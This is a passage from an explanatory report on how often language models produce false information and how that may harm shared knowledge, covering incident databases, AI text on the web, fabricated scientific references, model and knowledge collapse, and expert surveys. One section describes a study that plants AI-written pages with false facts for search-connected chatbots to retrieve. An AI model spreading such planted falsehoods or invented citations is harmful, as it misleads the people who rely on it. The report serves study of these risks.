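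| Rowe and colleagues | 575,000 Reddit posts about AI harms | Hallucinations and inaccuracies of all kinds | 16% |
| Rowe and colleagues | The same posts | Factual hallucinations only | 5% |
| Rao and colleagues | 869 incidents in the AI Incident Database | Misinformation | 13% |
| Rao and colleagues | 37,401 risks mentioned in developers' documentation | Misinformation | 10% |
| Rao and colleagues | 967 risks listed by researchers | Misinformation | 6% |
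| Allaham and colleagues | News articles on harmful effects of AI in six countries | Misinformation | 15% to 22%, depending on the country |

*Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) examines whether companies warn investors about the harms that their AI systems go on to cause. The researchers collected 9,001 incidents from three public databases and kept the 1,901 for which a company involved had filed reports both before and after the incident. They write that incidents of false information were about as common as "social system harms", such as disinformation and damage to the information ecosystem, of which there were 169. By that comparison, false information accounted for an estimated 9% of the 1,901 incidents.

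The coding rules use the MIT subdomains. The two that overlap most for wrong answers are "false information" and "lack of capability". The rules place each incident under only one of these two. Wrong information that misled someone counts as false information, while a wrong action, such as a car crash or an AI agent deleting files, counts as lack of capability. Company filings can be coded under both, so a warning about an AI "output or action that is incorrect" counts as each.

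The double counting therefore does not inflate the 9%, but it makes it easier to credit a company with a warning. One vague sentence about incorrect outputs would cover both a chatbot that misinforms a patient and a robot that injures a warehouse worker. The researchers matched one incident, in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot hallucinated in long conversations, with the company's earlier warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed". They accept that their disclosure figures are upper bounds.

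Even with such lenient matching, companies had not warned of the relevant type of risk, before or after, in half of the incidents. The figure was between 30% and 42% for the group of risks that includes false information, and 100% (all 65 incidents) for damage to the information ecosystem. Allmendinger and colleagues think the reason is financial. A customer misled by a chatbot can sue, as Moffatt did, but the public has no obvious claim for losing trust in its sources. This explanation fits the pattern but remains unproven, because they observed only what companies disclosed and not what the incidents cost.

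The study also provides some evidence on whether people can apply the MIT categories consistently, which the taxonomy's creators had not tested with outsiders. Two Anthropic models independently coded a sample of incidents and agreed on the type of risk with a kappa of 0.88 to 0.90. The main model's labels for 100 incidents also closely matched a human coder's, with a kappa of 0.92 across all labels. Detailed rules for close calls evidently make the coding more consistent. But the two models came from the same company and may make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two unconnected people would be.

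The 9% is a poor estimate of the share of language model incidents that involve false information, because the sample leaves out many chatbot incidents and includes many failures of driver-assistance systems and other products that generate no text. OpenAI, for example, is excluded because it does not file with the securities regulator, although the databases link it to more incidents than any filing company except Alphabet.

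Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, looked for harms that never reach the news. They used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 for complaints and worries about AI, and built a taxonomy from the results. They left out comments because their collection of them was incomplete. The hallucination category accounts for 16% of the matching posts, but it includes faulty code, wrong calculations and ignored instructions. Factual hallucinations, the closest match to the false answers discussed here, appear in 28,238 posts, or about 5%.

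Many of these posts describe small losses, such as time wasted on a wrong answer, and others mention incorrect tax advice. Nearly half of all the posts express general frustration. The search was also deliberately broad, and about 15 of the 50 model-selected posts that the researchers checked did not describe an AI harm. The figures are more useful for learning what users complain about than for counting injuries.

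*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compares recorded incidents with the risks that developers and researchers expect. Misinformation makes up 13% of the incidents, 10% of the risks in developers' documentation and 6% of those in an earlier version of the MIT repository. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers pay too little attention to misinformation.

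That conclusion is only partly convincing. The developers' risks come from model cards on the sharing site Hugging Face, documents that describe a model and its limitations. About 96% of the risk sections were exact copies of others, and the comparison counted the copies, so the 10% partly measures which text developers reuse. The researchers' 6% depends on how finely each author divided the subject. A list of expected risks also has a different purpose from a list of past events, and it should include dangers that have not happened yet.

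Some of the differences between the studies come from their definitions. Rao and colleagues' 13% covers the whole misinformation domain, including damage to the information ecosystem. Adding the 65 incidents of such damage to Allmendinger and colleagues' roughly 169 cases of false information raises their share from 9% to about 12%, close to Rao and colleagues' figure.

### Which errors leave a record

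An incident enters a database only if someone notices the harm, connects it to an AI system and makes it public:

recorded cases = harmful outputs × chance that someone notices × chance that a notice becomes a public record

Invented legal citations are more likely to be noticed and published than harmful medical answers from chatbots, so counts of recorded cases can misrepresent how common each error is. As a hypothetical example, suppose lawyers file 1,000 invented citations. Opponents or judges notice 60% of them, and half of those appear in a published ruling, which leaves 300 records. Suppose chatbots also give 100,000 harmful medical answers, but patients or doctors connect only 1% of them to the chatbot and publish 1% of those, which leaves 10 records. The database would show 30 times as many legal cases as medical ones, although the medical errors were 100 times as common.

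Courts are unusually good at recording errors. The opposing lawyer has a motive to check every citation and a complete set of real decisions to check against, and the judge then describes what happened in a ruling that is often public. But courts catch some kinds of error better than others. Hicks notes that AI's legal mistakes also include arguments that hurt the client in ways that are hard to notice. Searching for the citation would not reveal these, and the client may never learn that a better argument existed.

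Mistakes made in private have no opposing party to expose them. Someone who takes a useless supplement on a chatbot's advice may blame her age when she feels no better. If she suspects the chatbot, she may be too embarrassed to mention it, and her doctor has to keep the consultation confidential. A journal published the case of the man in Seattle because bromide poisoning is now rare. A report on a thousand people who each delayed seeing a doctor by a week would be less remarkable. Reddit posts record some private mistakes, but only those that users notice and choose to write about, and Reddit's users are disproportionately young, male and American.

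In Allmendinger and colleagues' sample, companies reported only 1.7% of the incidents in their own filings. The databases rely mostly on journalists, whose interests vary. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, found that 21.9% of Australian articles about AI's harmful effects covered misinformation, compared with 15.4% of Israeli ones. A database built from such coverage could show more misinformation in Australia even if chatbots misled people equally often in both countries. The study's sample is also selective, because the articles were in English and free to read.

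Slow epistemic harm is the least likely kind to be recorded as an incident. Coders following Allmendinger and colleagues' rules must identify an event, a harmed party and, if possible, the date the harm began. If a town gradually stops believing public notices, there may be no clear event or date to report, and no single false leaflet would explain the change. Rao and colleagues likewise point out that systemic harms take longer to appear and are harder to trace, so news outlets seldom report them.

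Rowe and colleagues found 12,623 posts by ordinary users, about 2% of the total, describing low-quality AI text and images flooding websites and search results. The posts are an early sign of harm because they show that some people have more trouble finding reliable material, but they don't show whether those people now believe more falsehoods or trust accurate sources less.

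## Evidence of harm to shared knowledge

People rely on others to check most of what they know. Few readers have tested a vaccine or counted the votes in an election, but they can rely on shared sources such as scientific papers, news reports and public notices. False outputs from language models could add errors to these sources, or lead people to distrust them even where they are accurate.

Some researchers look for harm to shared knowledge by counting things such as invented references in journals. Others build formal models to work out what would happen under certain assumptions. Still others ask experts what they expect.

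### How much of the web AI has written

Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran AI-detection software on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web (*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, 2026). For the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues tested English pages from the same archive (*How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, 2026). Dolezal, Alam and colleagues looked only at newly published pages (*The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, 2026).

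| Study | Share | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | 24% in August 2026 | Pages of any age and language with text that AI generated or edited |
| Visokay and colleagues | 33% in August 2026 | The same, for pages only in English |
| Bestvater and colleagues | 10% in July 2026 | English pages of any age with significant signs of AI writing |
| Bestvater and colleagues | Over a third in July 2026 | The same, for pages dated after ChatGPT's release |
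| Dolezal and colleagues | 35% by mid-2025 | New English pages that AI wrote or helped to write |

AI text is more common among new pages because much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Page age does not explain why one team found AI text on 33% of English pages and another on 10%, using the same archive a month apart. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes and left out pages with very little text, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share that one detector flagged. The teams may also have set different limits for how much AI editing counts. The "over a third" figure is less certain than it looks because only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew Research Center.

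AI text is most common on sites that few others link to. Visokay and colleagues found it on 27.5% of pages in the least-connected group of sites and 11.6% in the most-connected group, which includes Wikimedia and the European Union. The share was about 6% on US government and university domains and 29.5% on .com domains. Someone who mostly reads well-known sites will probably see less AI text than the overall share of 24%. But the overall share has grown by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the previous two years.

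None of these figures measures how much text is false. A bakery that uses a chatbot to edit the wording of its opening hours adds to the total without misleading anyone. The figures also miss some AI influence. *RAG Collapse* (2026) gives the example of a writer who asks ChatGPT for the best films of all time and then writes an article about them herself. A detector would classify the article as human-written, although its substance came from the model.

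Dolezal and colleagues tested accuracy by using a language model to extract up to five factual claims from each page and having 50 recruits search for evidence for or against them. Months with more AI text did not have a higher share of refuted claims. The correlation was −0.19, which chance could easily explain. This is evidence against a large decline in accuracy, but the study had only 33 monthly samples, so even a true correlation of 0.3 would probably have gone undetected. The recruits were also not specialists, and claims they could not verify did not count as false.

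Most Americans surveyed in the same study nevertheless believed they were encountering more false information as AI text spread. The published percentages for this question total 110%, but correcting one of them would hardly change the majority. Dolezal and colleagues suggest that the more immediate danger may be that people come to doubt everything they read online. The survey measured opinions about AI text, not whether respondents had stopped believing reliable sources.

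### Invented references in science

Scientific references are easier to check than ordinary claims, because a cited paper either exists or does not. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, searched for the titles of 111 million references from 2.5 million papers. Some references had always failed to match, for example because of formatting errors, so the researchers counted only the increase since language models became common:

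invented references = all references × (share unmatched now − share unmatched before)

One study estimates that four collections gained 146,932 invented references in 2025, assuming the trend up to August continued. In August, the rate of invented references was 0.27% in PubMed Central, a library of biomedical papers, and 1.91% on SSRN, where social scientists and lawyers post early drafts.

A second audit, led by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University, looked for individual fabricated references in PubMed Central papers. It appeared as a letter in *The Lancet*, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026). CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) reports that the team found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. The share of papers with at least one rose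 from one in 2,828 in 2023 to one in 277 in the first seven weeks of 2026.

The two audits give very different rates of invented references. Papers in Zhao and colleagues' PubMed Central sample had about 51 references each, so a rate of 0.27% means about 1,400 invented references per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51 per 10,000 papers at the end of 2025. One reason for the gap is that his team left out references without a PubMed identifier, as Practical Neurology notes, and an invented paper often has none. The team also did not estimate how many fakes it missed. Zhao and colleagues' method would count failed matches as invented references even if they came from some other cause that has grown since 2022. The steep rise is more certain than either rate, because the two teams found it using different methods.

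Studies of single fields also found the problem mainly in recent papers. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found nearly 300 papers with invented references at three language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, and half of those papers were from the most recent meeting. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 30 such references in 14 computing education papers and described them as still relatively rare.

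Existing checks catch few of these errors. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 79% of invented references pass moderation at arXiv, a large server for preprints (papers posted before peer review). When biology preprints were later published in journals, they found that 85% of the invented references remained in the published versions. Topaz told ThePrint that 98.4% of the papers his team flagged had not been corrected.

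About a quarter of references in medical journals already contained some error, but a reader can usually find the real study despite a wrong page number. If the study is invented, the claim it supports may still be true, but the reader can't check it against the source. In one 2025 paper on a surgical technique, Topaz's team found that 18 of the 30 references they could check were invented, so a surgeon could not tell from those references how well the technique works.

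Fake references can also make later checks less reliable. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of nonexistent works with entries in Google Scholar, created because other papers cite them. A careful author who looks one up may take the entry as confirmation that the work exists. This is the most direct measurement so far of damage to a shared source of knowledge, although neither audit tested whether any scientist or doctor came to believe something false.

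### Chatbots as a source, and planted pages

Errors in chatbots' answers can spread without appearing on any web page. Around half of US adults use chatbots, and 24% use them daily, according to Bestvater and colleagues. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans say they read AI summaries* found in February 2026 that 60% read the AI summaries above search results at least sometimes. These figures cover every use, including recipes and homework, so they only set an upper limit on how many people get news this way. Estimates of election use vary widely with the question asked, from 8% of voters to two in five Americans in the surveys described in an earlier section.

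Someone could also plant false pages for search-connected chatbots to find. *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web* (2026) describes a controlled test of this danger. The researchers collected ten top Google results for each of 1,000 questions, then used AI to write more pages, some of which replaced correct facts with plausible but wrong ones. Such a test can measure how badly a search tool performs with a given number of false pages, but not how many such pages propagandists have published or how often commercial chatbots use them.

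An AI judge rated only 52% of the original search results correct against the reference answers. A planted page may therefore replace one that was already wrong or unhelpful, so the harm depends on which page the chatbot would otherwise have used.

False information on web pages sometimes reaches users this way. In the Washington Post's test of voter guides, ChatGPT repeated an accidental error from a small website, and a deliberate falsehood could spread by the same route.

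### Model collapse

Developers train new models largely on text from the web, so errors and omissions in AI text published there could pass to later models. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues showed in *Nature* that models get worse when each one learns from text that the previous one generated, an effect called model collapse.

When language models are trained on the output of earlier models, rare facts disappear first. Suppose one page in 1,000 mentions that a certain mushroom is poisonous, and a model learns to mention it exactly that often. Someone then trains a second model only on 1,000 pages from the first. The chance that none of those pages includes the fact is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model cannot learn the fact from its training text, and neither can any later model trained only on its output. A fact that appears on ten pages in 1,000 has only about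 a 0.004% chance of being missing from the second model's training text.

*Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) calls this loss from limited samples "statistical approximation error" and lists two other sources of collapse. A model may be too simple to represent the data (functional expressivity error), or training may fail to find the best version of the model (functional approximation error). These errors accumulate because each generation of models adds new ones to those from earlier generations.

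The mushroom example assumes that developers discard the original pages. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) argues that collapse does not occur if they keep the real data and add AI text to it. The difference is easy to see in linear regression, a simple statistical method that fits a straight line to data. Let ε be the expected error, due to random noise, of a model trained on the real data alone. After *n* generations the error is:

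- **If new data replace old:** n × ε
- **If data accumulate:** (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²) × ε

After 100 generations, the error is 100 times as large if new data replace the old, but only 1.63 times as large if the data accumulate. When data accumulate, each new batch has less influence because the model also learns from all the earlier ones, and the increase never exceeds a factor of π²/6, or about 1.64. A follow-up paper, *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024), takes its title from this limit.

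*Strong Model Collapse* (2024) counters that mixing in real data does not generally solve the problem unless the share of AI text shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. *Strong Model Collapse* compares a model trained on mixed data with one trained on the same amount of real data, while the formula above describes whether errors keep growing. AI text could make every future model somewhat worse than one trained only on real data, but still not cause an endless decline. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) adds that when data accumulate, the share of real data can approach zero without causing collapse.

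The web accumulates text more than it replaces it, because many old pages survive and people still write new ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) cites work showing that a regular supply of new real data also prevents collapse. Developers can filter their training text, and they test models before release, so they would probably notice a severe decline. Model collapse is therefore a weak basis for predicting that society will lose what it knows. However, models still depend on people continuing to investigate and publish new facts, such as the side effects of next year's drugs.

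### Knowledge collapse

The economist Andrew Peterson's model of "knowledge collapse" is about people's choices. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition, a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. The model makes roughly these assumptions:

1. Knowledge has a common middle, which many sources cover, and rare parts at the edges.
2. AI mostly returns the middle.
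3. AI is cheaper to use than a full search.
4. People choose between the two according to what they expect to gain, and judge the value of rare knowledge partly from what others have found.

Imagine a doctor who sees an unusual rash. A full search of the literature takes an hour and covers rare diseases, while a chatbot takes five minutes and covers common ones. In simplified form, she will use the chatbot if:

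time saved > (chance that the answer is rare) × (value of finding it)

Each doctor may be making a sensible choice, but if most of them stop searching, they publish fewer reports of rare diseases. Later doctors then underestimate how often the answer is a rare disease and search even less. Collapse is not inevitable, since people who realise that rare knowledge is valuable can still do the full search.

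This narrowing is an epistemic harm that could happen even if every answer were true. False answers can add to it, for example if a chatbot confidently says that a rash has no rare causes.

The second assumption has better evidence than the others. Dolezal and colleagues found that the average similarity in meaning was 33% higher between AI pages than between human ones (0.070 compared with 0.053). Months with more AI text also had more similar pages overall. But this does not show that readers now know less, since they may still be able to find the older and rarer pages.

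Results differ in models that give people other options. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) summarises a simulation by Collins and colleagues based on Rogers' paradox, the finding that easy copying need not leave a population better off, because copiers depend on others to keep learning. The paradox remained when people could copy from an AI system, but disappeared when they could learn for themselves after a copied answer had failed. In a model by Baumann and colleagues, AI becomes less useful as more people use it, and welfare can fall below its pre-AI level.

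*Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticises a related model in which AI replaces the human effort that produces shared knowledge. The model's result depends on how sharply people cut their effort when AI can do the work, which the modellers did not measure. The model also assumes that AI cannot create general knowledge, which the paper considers increasingly hard to defend. The paper still accepts the central concern that each user saves effort while the loss of knowledge harms everyone. Researchers can use these models to decide what to measure, but not to determine whether a collapse has begun.

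### What 272 experts expect

In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts on AI risk to rate the 24 subdomains of the MIT repository. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then change their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

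For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that it might cause by 2030. The levels covered ten kinds of harm, three of which appear here:

| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Toxic or malicious content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Moderately offensive content at most |
| 2. Minor | Severe injuries but no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Up to harmful misinformation that affects thousands |
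| 3. Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Targeted harassment or incitement to violence |
| 4. Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Nationwide disinformation, mass radicalisation or social unrest |
| 5. Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Social breakdown, or a global breakdown of truth and trust |

Assuming no new safeguards, experts gave false information an average score of 3.44 on a five-level scale, the fifth-highest of the risks. An expert who assigned probabilities of 5%, 10%, 34%, 38% and 13% to the five levels, in order, would give this score. On average, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm at 12.8%, with an interval of 8.9% to 18.1%. With "pragmatic" safeguards, they put it at at least 5% but below 10%.

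The interval shows how much the average might change with a different sample of similar experts, not the range of their answers or how accurate those answers are. Only experts who said they knew about a risk rated its severity, and just 71 of the 272 listed false information as a field of expertise.

These percentages describe what experts believe, and Saeri and colleagues say that they are not calibrated real-world frequencies. Forecasts are calibrated by comparing many of them with what happened, but the years from 2025 to 2030 will happen only once, and there is no record of earlier catastrophes of this kind to count. Saeri and colleagues also acknowledge that specialists often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do, and that people who volunteer for such surveys may be unusually worried. The panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe,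 so the 12.8% for false information does not set it apart from most of the others.

Some comments suggest that experts were rating different things. The category covers false information that AI systems generate or spread "inadvertently", but one expert justified a high rating by the cost of scams, which have a separate category. The same expert gave the catastrophic threshold as $20 billion, but it is $100 billion on the scale. Another wrote that false information keeps fascist governments in power, a comment that seems to refer mainly to deliberate propaganda. The 12.8% is therefore a poor estimate of the danger from inadvertent chatbot errors.

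In a separate question, all the experts could name up to three risks that worried them most. About 59 of them (21.6%) chose "loss of consensus reality". If everyone had chosen three risks at random, each risk would have received 12.5%. The result shows that many specialists worry about this harm, but it does not measure how likely they think it is.

### The case that the fears are overblown

In 2023 the misinformation researchers Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier argued that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They addressed the worries that AI would make misinformation more plentiful, more convincing and better tailored to each reader.

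They answer the first by arguing that demand, not supply, limits misinformation. False stories were already plentiful and easy to produce before ChatGPT, but most people see few of them because they get their news from mainstream sources. A small group reads a lot of misinformation, often by seeking it out, and already has more than it can read. Suppose a woman reads 50 articles a week from outlets she trusts, and one is false. If AI multiplies the number of false articles online by ten, she still has time for only 50 and will probably choose the same outlets.

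On this view, better fakes would also make little difference. People could already forge photographs and write convincing lies, and even crude falsehoods often succeed because their readers want to believe them. Tailored messages still have to reach their targets, and there was little evidence that tailoring makes them much more persuasive. Later experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues support this last point, as personal information never added more than one percentage point to a model's persuasive effect.

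Other recent evidence fits the argument. AI text has grown most on sites with few links from other sites, and Dolezal and colleagues found no sign that it had made the web less accurate. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have seen little sign of people widely sharing the output of AI influence operations. One member of Saeri and colleagues' panel thought that the added harm "has a ceiling", because people already get misinformation from sources such as television news.

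The argument is weaker where a small audience can do great damage. If only 1% of people believe a false story, a few of them may still attack the person it accuses. Supply can also matter when demand suddenly rises, as in the first hour after an explosion, when many people want news and reliable reports do not yet exist. Estimates of how much misinformation people see also depend on the definition, because a count of known false stories leaves out misleading articles in respectable newspapers.

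### Errors from trusted assistants

Simon, Altay and Mercier were chiefly concerned with content that people make or spread to mislead others. Limited demand for falsehoods provides less protection against the unintended errors of a trusted assistant. The traveller who asks a chatbot about British traffic rules wants the truth but gets an error, and she is already paying attention because she asked the question. Such errors can also reach careful people who would never visit a dubious website.

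Part of the sceptical case still applies, because what matters is how the assistant compares with the source it replaced:

change in false beliefs = questions × (a₁ × e₁ − a₀ × e₀)

Here *e* is the share of answers that are wrong and *a* is the share of wrong answers that people believe, for the assistant (1) and the old source (0). Suppose a chatbot gets 6% of voting questions wrong and people believe 80% of its errors, while a hurried web search misleads them 8% of the time. The chatbot then causes 48 false beliefs per 1,000 questions and the search causes 80, so switching to the chatbot leaves people better informed. If the chatbot's error rate were 12%, it would cause 96 and leave them worse informed. The audits measured error rates for chatbots but mostly did not test the sources people would have used instead.

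Shared knowledge also depends on whether people make the same mistake. If a chatbot gives 50,000 people wrong answers to different questions, a friend or a newspaper can still correct each of them. But if they all get the same wrong answer about postal ballots, a friend who asked the same question will confirm the mistake. Switching to another company's chatbot may not help. All six models in the Institute for Strategic Dialogue's audit gave the same outdated rule for Pennsylvania in at least one language. Of the 18 models that Google's researchers tested for their benchmark *Humanity's First Exam*, 15 failed the same question.

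Researchers could use a shared error like the Pennsylvania one to measure how chatbots affect a population's beliefs. They would survey voters about the rule, compare chatbot users with similar non-users, and repeat the survey after the companies had corrected the answer. If the mistaken belief were more common among users and then declined mainly among them, that would be good evidence that chatbots had changed what the public believed. None of the measurements above includes such a comparison.
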